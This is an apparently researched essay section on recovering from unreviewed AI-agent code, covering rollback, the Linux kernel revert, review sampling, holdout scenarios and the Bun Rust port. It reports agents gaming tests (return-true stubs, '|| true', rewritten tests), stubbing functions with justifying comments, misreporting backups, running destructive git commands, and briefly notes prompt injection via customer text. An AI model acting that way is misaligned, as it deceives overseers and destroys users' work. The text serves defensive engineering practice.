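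Vanlightly describes a second case from the same month, in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. It then moved each file to the missing folder, which destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in that folder. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should depend on systems outside the agent, such as backups it can read but not alter, because the error that causes the damage can also ruin the agent's attempt to repair it.

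In the invented example, someone on the team should look up which backups the database provider keeps and test a restore on a separate machine. They shouldn't rely on an agent's assurance that a good backup exists, because an agent can be wrong about this, as Replit's was when it said there were none.

### Checkpoints and snapshots

A checkpoint is a saved state of a project that a user can return to. Checkpoints can cover more than Git does, but users need to know what each one contains. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, a rollback discards "all changes made after that point". These include the user's edits, the agent's edits, database changes, and the context of the conversation with the agent. A team that rolls back would therefore lose any work its people did after the checkpoint, comparable to the 12 human commits.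 It might also lose the conversation with the agent, so it should export that first.

According to the same passage, a rollback affects the "entire development environment". A team with a separate live database shouldn't assume that the rollback covers that database too. Keeping the live database separate from the development environment makes it harder for an agent to destroy live data, but the team then needs to know how to restore each one.

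Other companies sell snapshots as protection against agents. Rubrik, a security company, released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that can restore files, databases, configurations and code repositories. It uses snapshots of environments that Rubrik's product already monitors, so it can't restore a system the customer never connected. Devvret Rishi, a general manager at Rubrik, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a customer's control are harder to reverse.

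Restoring a snapshot also tends to undo too much, because it removes good changes along with bad ones. In the same article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC suggests handling critical tasks, such as updating a database, with an ordinary script instead of an agent. The script would write an "undo file" that records the original state or the exact reverse of each operation. If the second migration in the invented example had worked this way, it would have saved the delivery notes just before dropping them, and the team wouldn't need the midnight backup.

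### The Linux kernel's attempt at mass reversal

In April 2021, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, considered undoing several years of changes from the University of Minnesota. In August 2020, researchers there had used false names to submit changes, some of them deliberately faulty, to test whether reviewers would notice. They published a paper about it and called the changes "hypocrite commits". When the university sent a new batch of poor changes the following April, many developers suspected another experiment.

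Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, responded by proposing to revert everything from the university's email addresses until someone had checked it. *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* (Kroah-Hartman, 2021), the first message in the series, listed 190 "easy" reverts and another 68 commits that needed manual work. Other developers had already reverted or corrected some of the 68, which he took as proof that the university's submissions were "almost universally wrong". He wrote that "it's better to be safe" for now and promised to resubmit any valid changes later.

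By late on the first evening, 24 of the 190 reverts had drawn replies asking to keep the original change, according to Sudip Mukherjee's count, which appears in a later reply by Kroah-Hartman (2021). Machek (2021), a kernel developer, replied the next day that he didn't think a huge revert was a good idea.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then organised a review of 435 commits, including work that the researchers had sent from other addresses. Lu (2021), one of the Minnesota researchers, quotes the board's report in full in his reply, *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. It gives these results:

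| Result | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or reverted | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the kernel had dropped the code | 12 |
| Older than the research group, with no obvious problems | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

So 80% of the commits were correct, and for each one that still needed fixing there were about nine good ones. Most of the group's work consisted of small bug fixes, such as releasing memory that a driver no longer needed. Reverting a correct fix puts the bug back. The fear behind the mass reversal also turned out to be unfounded, because the board found that reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid change in the experiment. They accepted one of the researchers' changes, but it was valid. (The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming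 Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that all the experimental changes were stopped at review, which doesn't quite fit with that acceptance.)

According to board member Ted Ts'o's comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), developers reviewed each of the 190 reverts, and Kroah-Hartman dropped a revert if the original change proved valid. The reverts therefore never went into the main kernel as a block. The final series had seven plain reverts and 31 sets that removed a faulty change and then fixed the original problem properly. On 13 May, Kroah-Hartman (2021) announced that he had merged the series into his own part of the kernel, apart from a few changes that people had asked him to drop. The process had taken about three weeks, and the board thanked 85 reviewers in its report.

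A commenter on the LWN page still thought that an immediate revert was right, because a project's first duty is to its users. Another replied that "you can't just blindly revert 400 patches made since 2018". An immediate revert would be right if an attacker had succeeded in getting malicious code into the kernel, and no one could rule that out on the first day. But much of the code was years old by then, and removing it would also have been risky.

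The 80% figure doesn't transfer to unreviewed agent code, since kernel maintainers had already reviewed the university's commits once. The kernel changes were also much smaller. The 190 reverts altered 1,132 lines, about six each, while the average agent commit in the invented example touches about 270. Reviewers could judge the kernel fixes one at a time and keep the good ones, but it would be much harder to extract the good parts of nine nights of work in which later commits build on earlier ones. But the team in the invented example has added only 12 commits since then, so going back completely and then bringing in good pieces is more practical for it than it was for the kernel. The team should still list what the agent fixed, including any security updates to outside packages, so that it doesn't restore old faults without noticing.

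### Rollback instead of faster review

Some engineers want rollback to be the main defence against bad agent code. Rousseau reports that AI is the primary author of over 80% of pull requests at Rootly, and that review is the bottleneck. He thinks an extra hour of engineering is better spent on detecting and reversing failures than on speeding up review. Rootly is building tests that run on a realistic copy of its live system, staged releases, kill switches, and automatic rollback when the service uses up its allowance of errors too quickly. Rousseau's main argument is that agents increasingly write correct code but run it against the wrong system, a mistake that reviewers are unlikely to notice from the diff.

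His company sells software for managing incidents, so it has an interest in the answer, and he admits, "I won't claim it works yet". In his own example, review wouldn't have caught the wrong flag, but rollback didn't help for hours either, because nobody knew there was anything to undo.

Automatic rollback works only if a fault produces a signal before the release is complete. At Vercel's pace, the four stages take 24 hours. Suppose the agent in the invented example broke the calculation for annual renewals. The change would pass all four stages if no customer's renewal fell due that day, and it might take months for anyone to complain. A hole in the permission checks could produce no errors, because the program would process unauthorized requests as if they were allowed.

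Such failures happen even at well-equipped companies. According to paddo, Microsoft had staged rollout and a saved good configuration for Azure Front Door, its content delivery network, in October 2025, but valid customer settings still triggered a dormant bug and caused an eight-and-a-half-hour outage. Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes that had passed its internal tests, and promised more gradual rollouts. But paddo points out that releasing a change to 5% of users for six hours doesn't help if the problem only emerges from complaints three weeks later.

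By the time a hidden fault appears, going back may no longer be practical. The last trusted version could be hundreds of commits behind, with months of customer data stored in a newer format. The team would then have to fix the fault in the current version, which requires someone to understand the code.

The kernel review gives a rough idea of how long faults can last. The reviewers classed 64 of the university's commits as incorrect, not counting one removed at its author's request. Other developers had already fixed 25 of these during ordinary work. The remaining 39 were still in the kernel when the review began in April 2021, although the group had made most of its contributions between 2018 and mid-2020. Some may never have harmed anyone, but the developers found them only by rereading the code.

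## Having people read the changes

A team that can't undo the agent's changes, or wants to keep them, can have people read the new code. Margaret-Anne Storey and the programmers Addy Osmani and Mario Zechner argue that a team can rely on a system only if somebody can explain how it works. Tests can pass even when nobody can, so the team may not notice the problem. The three differ on how much reading this takes, which matters a lot when there are 38,000 lines.

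### Why somebody has to be able to explain the code

Storey starts from computer scientist Peter Naur's 1985 idea that a program includes both its source code and a theory in its developers' minds about what the program does, how the code carries out their intentions, and how they can change it. No single person needs to know the whole theory, but somebody on the team has to know each part. Storey therefore suggests requiring at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before the team releases it.

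Tech Lead Journal's *From Technical Debt to Triple Debt*, an interview with Storey, gives a fuller account of the student team that got stuck in week eight. The team was taking Startup Studio, a University of Victoria course in which software and business students build a product in one term. At the start of the 2025 course, Storey's teaching assistant showed that he could rebuild in minutes a product that had taken him the whole term a year earlier. Storey encouraged the students to use AI, write tests and record their decisions. They had working products within a few weeks.

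When simple changes became hard, the teacher asked her students to describe their architecture. They couldn't do it well, and they didn't know which of them understood which part. One team came to a halt. On another, a student with more work experience persuaded the others to roll back and rebuild parts of the product before it broke. This is one teacher's account of one course, with no slower team for comparison, so it can't show that lost understanding was the only cause. It does show that a team can lose track of its own product within about two months.

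Osmani's argument is mostly about tests. He points out that a suite covering everything a program can do would often be more complex than the program, so a team that can't understand the program might not understand the suite either. He also doubts that approval means someone understood the change, because engineers approve code they don't fully follow, and their approval leads colleagues to trust it.

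Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that agents make code review harder. Reviewers used to check reasoning that the author could explain, but an agent's reasoning is usually lost once it has produced the diff. The reviewer then has to work out why the change was made as well as whether it is right. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

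Many reviewers report something similar. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 more. A few hundred of those surveyed compared their reviews with those they did before AI. Of these, 49% said they now more often meet authors who can't explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happens less often.

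Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, is more worried about small mistakes that pile up. A duplicated function or a pointless layer of code does little harm alone, and people write them too. But people write slowly, learn from their mistakes, and clean up when the code becomes painful to work with. An agent repeats the same mistakes and can add 20,000 lines in a few hours. If nobody reads the changes, the team notices the problem only when it tries to add a feature and can't because of how the existing code is built. By then, Zechner argues, the tests that agents wrote are "equally untrustworthy", and the team can tell whether the product works only by trying it out by hand.

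Zechner doesn't expect more agents to fix this easily. An agent has to find code before it can repair or reuse it, and the larger the codebase, the smaller the share of the relevant code it finds. A person who understands the system can tell the agent what it missed. Zechner says his evidence is anecdotal and acknowledges that somebody may have made unsupervised agents work for a serious product, though he has found no sign of it among his peers.

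Zechner recommends limiting how much code agents write each day to what the team can review, and writing the architecture and interfaces by hand. Willison (2026) agrees with him about the danger but isn't convinced that writing by hand is the best answer. In the invented example, the agent wrote about 4,200 lines a night. At an assumed reading speed of 400 lines an hour, keeping up would have taken ten and a half hours of reading every day. Zechner's limit would have prevented the problem, but the team now has to deal with the code already there.

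### Reading in order of possible damage

The team should first sort the changes by the worst harm a mistake in each could cause. In the invented example, refunds, logins, database scripts and anything that sends customers' data elsewhere would go at the top, and the layout of the help pages at the bottom. Sorting by file or function makes more sense than sorting by commit, because a later commit may have replaced what an earlier one added. The exceptions are commits with lasting effects outside the code, such as the two migrations.

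Reviewers should start with the checks that the agent may have weakened. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* treats any such change as a reason to stop until somebody justifies it. The guide covers review before merging, but its questions work just as well afterwards. Did the agent remove, rename or skip any tests? Did it lower the share of the code that tests must run? Did the test server stop running on some pull requests, or start running some steps only under certain conditions? An agent can also add `|| true` to a test command, which makes the server record a success even when the tests fail.

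Osmani likewise reads changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. The invented team would therefore start by comparing the 60 rewritten test files with the trusted versions, to learn how much it can rely on passing tests.

The reader next checks interfaces, permissions (who can now do what) and data handling (what the program stores, deletes and sends out). An interface is the point where one part of a program, or an outside program, calls another part. Interfaces are usually short, and a lot of other code depends on them, perhaps including some of the 12 human commits.

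If the agent built a feature that passes customers' text to a language model, a customer may be able to give the model instructions through that text. Reviewers can easily overlook this danger because the code can look normal, and the harmful text arrives later as data.

The reader then traces one important request from start to finish. GitHub's guide recommends following the most critical path, trying values such as zero, the maximum and nothing at all, and looking for a permission check on every branch. Suppose the reader in the invented example follows a refund. The server confirms that the customer owns the order, calculates the amount, records it, and sends the payment request to the provider. But orders paid partly with a gift card take a different branch, which skips the ownership check. Each function looks fine on its own and no test uses a gift card, so the reader finds the fault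 only by following both branches to the end.

After that, somebody should explain each critical module to the rest of the team. Storey recommends walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write. In the Tech Lead Journal interview, she notes that a ticked box for human review doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the code. Explaining can also expose faults. The day before the interview, she was describing her own tool's architecture to someone when she realised she had designed part of it badly.

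A fluent explanation can still be wrong, so the team should test it. Storey considers unexpected results from a change a reliable sign that the developer who made it is missing some understanding. The team could ask the person explaining the refund module to predict what a small change will do, and then make that change on a test copy.

Reading out an agent's summary doesn't count as explaining. Storey (2026) warns that generated explanations can make a team look as if it understands the system, which makes gaps in its understanding harder to notice. Good documentation isn't enough either. Storey compares a thoroughly documented system to a junction with so many road signs that a visitor misses the one they need. Developers learn a system by working on it, much as drivers learn such a junction by driving through it a few times.

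Willison reports Geoffrey Litt's argument that people need to understand the code well enough to take part in deciding what to do next, which doesn't require knowing every line. For code that fetches some data and outputs it in a standard format, Willison thinks it's enough to try the feature and glance over the code. He is much more concerned when nobody can reason about the core of an application.

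The team should save what people learn from reading the changes. Storey's Cognitive Tours tool stores a route through a project's code, decisions and other records. The person who traced the refund could save that route for the next person who has to change the refund code.

Some modules will be too hard for anyone to understand, and the team should rewrite or remove these. Storey suggests having an agent build the feature again with different tests or a different design, since generating code now takes little effort and directing the agent can help people understand the feature. This helps only if somebody reads the new version, so the team should ask for it in small pieces. Removing code is simpler when nothing uses it. To check whether a suspect function is used, the team can record every call to it for a few weeks, though that won't reveal a job that runs once a year.

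### The volume objection

Critics object that there is too much code for people to read. Assuming a reading speed of 400 lines an hour, 38,000 lines would take 95 hours, and at half that speed they would take 190. Newman and colleagues' typical respondent spends six to ten hours a week on review, so even at the faster speed, one such person would need roughly 10 to 16 weeks if they reviewed nothing else. Five people could finish in two or three weeks, but each would know only a fifth of the code.

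GitHub's guide allows ten minutes for each pull request. At ten minutes per commit, 140 commits would take about 23 hours, but the reviewer would have to read more than 1,600 lines an hour. Ten minutes is enough to check a commit's tests and trace one path through its code, but not to understand everything in it.

People also review changes less carefully when they have too much to read. In the survey, 47% said they now more often review less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happens less often, and 56% agreed that review drains them more than before. One interviewee said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line." Even a reviewed change can contain a mistake that takes broad knowledge to notice. Another interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed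 only after merging it.

One company's records suggest that less reading may not lead to more visible faults. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that set out to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment, but the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed about the same.

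These figures are evidence against the view that careful human reading is what keeps faults out. They are weaker evidence about hidden faults, because a team reverts or fixes only what it has noticed. Automated review also spread through the company over the same period and may have caught what people missed. The figures also can't show whether anyone could still explain the code.

Osmani accepts the objection. He says the idea of a human reading every line is "over", and that people should instead sample and spot-check, and read most closely the code where a mistake would do serious harm. However, sampling and reading by risk find different faults.

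### What a random sample can show

Suppose that 7 of the 140 agent commits in the invented example are harmful, and somebody reads 30 commits chosen at random. The reader misses all seven only if every one of them is among the 110 unread commits. The probability of this is 110/140 for the first harmful commit. If the first is unread, 109 of the remaining 139 commits are also unread, so the probability for the second is 109/139, and so on for all seven:

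110/140 × 109/139 × 108/138 × 107/137 × 106/136 × 105/135 × 104/134 ≈ 0.18

So there is about an 82% chance that the sample contains at least one harmful commit. For a sample of n commits from a total of N, of which H are harmful, the general formula is

P(miss all) = C(N − H, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

This assumes that the reader recognises every harmful commit they see. If they recognise only 60%, they catch any particular harmful commit with probability 30/140 × 0.6 ≈ 0.129. They miss all seven with probability of about (1 − 0.129)⁷ ≈ 0.38, which leaves a 62% chance of catching at least one. (The second calculation treats the seven as independent, but the exact answer also rounds to 62%.)

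The chance of success depends heavily on how many harmful commits there are:

| Harmful commits among the 140 | Chance that a sample of 30 finds at least one | Same, if the reader recognises 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 13% |
| 3 | 52% | 34% |
| 7 | 82% | 62% |
| 20 | over 99% | 94% |

Even if the reader finds nothing wrong in a random sample of 30 commits, the agent's other commits may include several harmful ones. If there were 11 harmful commits in total, the sample would contain none of them 6.3% of the time. With 12, this falls to 4.8%. So at 95% confidence, a clean sample rules out 12 or more harmful commits but leaves up to 11 possible, which is almost 8% of the agent's commits. This assumes the reader recognizes every harmful commit in the sample. If the reader recognizes only 60% of them, a clean sample leaves up to 20 possible. Thirty average commits contain about 8,100 lines,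 which take about 20 hours to read.

Reading a sample of the changes works well for finding common faults. If Zechner is right that agents repeat their mistakes, the same error may appear in 20 commits, and the reviewer will almost certainly see it at least once. The team can then search the rest of the code for copies.

A single disastrous commit is much harder to find this way. A sample of 30 of the 140 commits has only a 21% chance of including it, and the team would have to read 133 for a 95% chance. The formula also counts every harmful commit equally, whether it misspells a label or exposes every customer's address.

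Sampling commits also works poorly for faults that result from two changes together. Suppose one commit adds a page for administrators that relies on an existing permission check, and another commit loosens that check. Each might look reasonable by itself. The chance that a random sample of 30 commits includes both is under 5%, and even then the reader has to connect them.

### Letting risk decide what to read

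Defenders of human review reply that the team can choose which commits to read instead of picking them at random. Osmani bases the amount of review on three factors. The first is the damage if the code breaks, which could range from none to lost money or leaked personal data. The second is how long the code will live, since a prototype may be gone in a month while other code lasts for years. The third is how many people need to understand it.

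Osmani would give a configuration change an automatic style check and a quick look. A change to payments would get tests, two different automated reviewers, a security check, and a review by that system's owner. He also describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, releases about 40 pull requests a day, and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans beforehand and has an automated gate check the result. Osmani thinks this is reasonable for Chen, who has no large team or decade-old system to look after, but expects a team with many users would get into trouble by copying him.

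Suppose a tenth of the changed lines in the invented example deal with payments, permissions or stored data. Reading those 3,800 lines would take nine and a half hours at the assumed speed, or 19 hours at half that speed. A small team could manage either in a week.

Reading by risk also improves the odds of finding a single disastrous commit. Suppose the team's ranking has a 70% chance of placing that commit among the 20 riskiest. If the team reads those 20 and a random 10 of the other 120, its chance of reading the disastrous commit is 0.7 + 0.3 × 10/120 ≈ 0.73, compared with 0.21 for 30 random commits. But the team learns very little about the other 120. Even if reviewers recognize every harmful commit they read, finding none in the random 10 still leaves up to 29 harmful commits possible among the 120, at 95% confidence.

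A change can rate high on one of the three variables and low on another. The migration that dropped the delivery notes has already run and will never run again, so hardly anyone needs to understand it for long. But it destroyed data, so somebody has to read it now. The team shouldn't average the variables, because the risk of severe damage is enough reason to read a change closely, while a long life and many maintainers are reasons to have someone explain it to the others.

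Reviewers already work partly like this. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 57% said they now pay attention more selectively within a change, and 36% said they judge the risk first. Respondents rated both among the more helpful ways to manage their attention, but the study didn't measure whether these habits let more faults through. The survey also found that 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. A reviewer focused on design could easily approve the refund module and miss the one branch without an ownership check.

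Ranking is the hardest part, because the team has to judge how dangerous code is before reading it. File names and sizes help only a little, and the mail fix looked like a small local repair. Osmani's quick look at configuration changes could also miss a serious error, since one wrong setting kept a feature broken for hours at Rootly. A team can reduce the risk of misjudging a changed file by asking what else in the product depends on it. If nobody can answer, the file belongs near the top of the list.

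## Testing behaviour with checks the agent could not alter

A team can also judge the agent's changes without reading them, by running the software and comparing what it does with what it should do. Supporters point out that customers see the software's results, such as whether a refund arrives and whether the amount is right, rather than its code. A test can check both, however many lines the agent wrote, and a computer can run thousands of these tests overnight.

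Testing the code's behaviour can help restore trust only if the agent couldn't change the tests. In the invented example, the agent rewrote 60 test files, so the team needs tests from another source, such as the last trusted version, recordings of real use, or people who know what the product is supposed to do.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM makes software that controls who can use a company's systems. In July 2025, its co-founder and chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, started a team of three engineers who would write no code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), he sets out the rules that people must neither write code nor review it. According to StrongDM, people decide what the system should do and which situations it must handle, and agents write and correct the code until it passes the tests.

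The team didn't get far until it added tests, and then the agent began taking shortcuts. A function containing only `return true` passes any test that expects the answer "true". An agent can also rewrite a test to match the code if both are in the same codebase. So the team started writing scenarios, which describe something a user wants to do from start to finish. A scenario might follow a new employee who joins the finance department, gets access to its documents, and loses that access after moving to another job.

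A holdout scenario describes required behaviour and is kept where the agent that writes the code can't see or edit it. StrongDM's AI team often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase, much as machine-learning researchers hold back some data from training to test a model. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to Cem Kaner's 2003 work on scenario testing and compares it to paying an outside team to try to break the product.

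Much of StrongDM's software contains language models, which can respond differently to the same request, so one successful run is weak evidence. The team therefore replaced pass or fail with a score it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

A language model judges whether each run succeeds. Suppose 50 scenarios run 20 times each and 970 of the 1,000 runs succeed, for a score of 97%. The 30 failures could be harmless and scattered across scenarios, or they could include all 20 runs of the scenario that tests whether a dismissed employee loses access. Nobody should use the product in the second case, so the team has to check each scenario's score as well as the total. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that no industry standard defines a sufficient score, and that an AI judge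 may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

The software also has to work with other companies' services, and thousands of test runs an hour would exceed those services' limits. StrongDM's agents therefore built working imitations, or "twins", of Okta (which manages logins), Jira, Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that responds to requests in the same way. Jay Taylor, who created the twins, aimed to make them fully compatible with the popular code libraries that programmers use to connect to each service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each twin with the live service until it stops finding differences. The team can also use twins to safely test failures that it couldn't cause in the real service. But if a twin is inaccurate,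 or the real service later changes, the agents will write code that works only with the twin.

All of this is the company's own account. McCarthy's post gives no satisfaction scores, no fault rates and no comparison with code that people reviewed. Willison visited the team in October 2025 and saw demonstrations of the twins and a swarm of simulated users. He can confirm that the system existed, but not how often the finished software fails. He also thinks the method is far less interesting if it really costs $20,000 a month per engineer.

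The project's later history doesn't show how well the code worked. Delinea, another security company, finished buying StrongDM on 5 March 2026, as Ordman (2026) announced in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*. McCarthy now runs a company called Diffusion and builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to an undated speaker biography on Sched, a conference-schedule site.

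It's also unclear how strictly StrongDM hides its scenarios. McCarthy writes that specifications and scenarios "drive" the agents, which keep working until the software converges. An agent that revises its code after each failed scenario gradually learns what the scenarios check, even if it never reads them. A team that copies this method should therefore reserve some scenarios for a final check and not tell the agent the results.

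### Restoring the old tests

The easiest independent tests to get are the ones from before the agent changed the code. The team makes a separate copy of the current version that the agent can't write to, replaces its tests with those from the last trusted version, and runs them (`git restore --source` followed by the trusted commit's hash fetches the old files). The team should also restore the tests' helper programs, sample data and settings, because an agent can weaken a test by editing any of these.

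Suppose that in the invented example, 41 of the 60 restored test files pass, 11 fail and eight can't run. Whatever the 41 check still works. For each of the 11, somebody has to decide whether the team asked for the change in behaviour. The other eight call functions that the agent renamed or removed, so a person has to rewrite those tests before they can run. The team can avoid this problem in future by testing through the pages and interfaces that customers use, because these change less often than the functions behind them.

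### Recording what the old version did

A team can supplement its old tests with characterization tests, which record a program's output for a given input and then check that later versions produce the same output. The team doesn't have to work out the right answer beforehand. In the invented example, the last trusted version charges €2.00 in tax on three items at €3.33 each, so the test checks that the current version also charges €2.00.

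The team should make these recordings with the last trusted version, because recording the current version would turn the agent's mistakes into expected results. (Recording the current version is still useful just before a repair, to find out whether the repair changes anything else.) Recordings of the trusted version also preserve its mistakes, so a test may fail because the agent fixed something. They can't cover a feature the agent added, since the trusted version has no result to record.

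A differential test runs the same inputs through both versions, and somebody examines every difference in the output. For a product that handles customers' requests, the team could do this in five steps:

1. Record real requests and remove personal data and passwords.
2. Give each version its own copy of the same database, and run the two migrations on the current version's copy.
3. Replace the payment and email services with imitations, so that no customer pays twice, and give both versions the same clock and random numbers.
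4. Send both versions the same requests in the same order.
5. Compare the responses, the final contents of the databases, and the messages that each version tried to send.

Before comparing the two versions, the team should run two copies of the old version and compare their outputs. The agent can't have caused any difference between these copies. A common cause is a randomly generated order number, which the team can exclude from the comparison.

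### An invented case with 37 differences

In the invented example, the team replays 10,000 requests that it recorded in the week before the agent's first night. Both versions give the same response to 9,963 of them. Two people spend an afternoon sorting the other 37 by cause:

| Difference in the current version | Responses | Did the team ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exported order lists have a new column for discount codes | 15 | Yes |
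| Some orders say "partly refunded" instead of "paid" | 8 | Yes |
| Customers whose login has expired see a clearer message | 7 | Yes |
| Tax differs by one cent | 5 | No |
| Delivery sheets lack the customer's notes | 2 | No |

The tax error comes from rounding. The old version added up the prices and rounded the tax once. For three €3.33 items, 20% of €9.99 is €1.998, which rounds to €2.00. The current version rounds the tax on each item first, so €0.666 becomes €0.67 and the three items total €2.01 in tax. Both methods agree on every order with a single item, so a test that used only such orders would pass.

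Five responses in 10,000 can understate how often the tax was wrong. If only 400 of the requests placed an order, the current version got the tax wrong on 1.25% of orders. The two delivery sheets understate the damage even more, because the migration deleted the notes of every customer who had any. The team therefore has to investigate the cause of each difference, however few responses it affects.

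After repairing both faults, the team runs the test again and expects 30 differences with three known causes. It can set the comparison to accept these differences, but the exceptions should be narrow. The team can accept the new discount column, for example, but accepting every change to the exported lists would hide any later fault in them.

Examining 37 responses takes much less time than reading 38,000 lines, which is why this method is so attractive. How much the 9,963 matching responses show depends on how common a fault is. If a fault affects a share p of requests, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one affected request is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰:

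| Requests affected | Chance that 10,000 requests include one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

The team should also add rare but important requests, such as annual renewals. This will probably help more than replaying another week of ordinary traffic.

### Generating inputs from stated properties

Property-based testing doesn't need recordings. Somebody states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a program generates hundreds or thousands of inputs and looks for one that breaks it. For refunds, one rule could be that the customer never gets back more than they paid:

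0 ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ ≤ p

Here p is the payment for an order and r₁ to rₖ are its refunds. Suppose a generated order with six items and four refunds breaks this rule. The testing tool removes items and lowers amounts as long as the rule still fails. It might end up with a single one-cent item refunded twice, a case where someone can see the problem almost immediately.

The rules have to be strong enough to exclude useless programs. A refund function that never pays anyone satisfies the rule above, much as `return true` satisfied StrongDM's early tests. The team could add a second rule that the customer receives every valid refund in full.

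Another rule could be that no customer can refund someone else's order. The reader who traced refunds in the invented example found that refunds of orders paid partly with a gift card skip the ownership check. The 10,000 recorded requests didn't reveal this, because no customer had tried to refund a stranger's order that week. A generator can attempt such refunds on many random orders. If a fifth of those orders are paid partly with a gift card, the chance that 100 of them include none is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion, so the test is almost certain to find the flaw.

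This method also works on features the agent added, since it needs no old version to compare with. But somebody has to think of each rule and remember to include gift cards among the generated orders.

### The Bun port

Bun, which is downloaded over 22 million times a month, runs and packages software written in JavaScript and TypeScript. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Bun sometimes crashed because it used memory it had already released, and sometimes it failed to release memory. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to move 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner has an interest in the result because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a prerelease version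 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

The port was possible largely because Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript. The tests run programs through Bun and check the results, so the suite that checked the Zig version could also check the Rust version. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 individual checks.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents also worked out when the program should release each piece of memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others reviewed the translation, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate sessions, could not see the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

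In one case, the new code used a library to close a data channel after a short delay, but Rust would have freed the channel's memory immediately. The library would then have used that memory and freed it again. The code compiled without errors, but a reviewing agent found the fault by looking for ways the code could fail.

The first full run went wrong after about two minutes. One agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted edits, including those of other agents in the same directory. Another restored stashed edits, and then an agent ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards uncommitted edits. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid these commands. To speed things up, he also split the work among four copies of the repository, each with 16 agents. At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

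The completed translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He usually responded to bad code by changing the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting it by hand.

Next, the tests ran on the test servers, where 972 test files failed at first and only 23 failed two days later. One earlier test had failed because of an improvement. It expected Bun to report an error for a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version used less memory and could read the file.

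On 14 May the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Sumner checked that the tests were really running and merged the port, which added 1,009,272 lines. He had read much, but not all, of the new code alongside the old. The models cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

#### What the suite missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it, whereas Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of the version that users install. One of these expressions also added a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page while a developer edits it. The installed version skipped that step, so refreshing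 broke for some projects, although it still worked in the developers' debug version.

In another case, an agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the Zig version used a calculated size. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit. In a less serious regression, the package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

Nineteen faults is few for half a million lines, but the count includes only those noticed in the eight weeks after the merge. Critics expected many more because of how the new code handled memory. Rust has an `unsafe` keyword for code in which the programmer, not the compiler, must ensure that certain operations are safe. nlsmdn's *Slopcoding at 90k GitHub Stars* counts more than 13,000 unsafe blocks across 56% of the files, about twice the density in Deno, a similar program written in Rust. Within a day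 of the merge, somebody reported that a basic function read memory the program had already released.

Sumner's count is similar, but he notes that the unsafe blocks contain only about 27,000 of roughly 780,000 lines. He left the blocks in at first because he wanted a close translation, with the same structure and as few changes in behaviour as possible, so that his team could still maintain it. He planned to reduce them gradually after the release, though some will remain because Bun uses libraries written in C and C++. This order makes sense for testing, since the cause of a difference is easier to find if the design hasn't changed too. But it also means that the passing tests didn't show that the port had achieved its purpose of memory safety.

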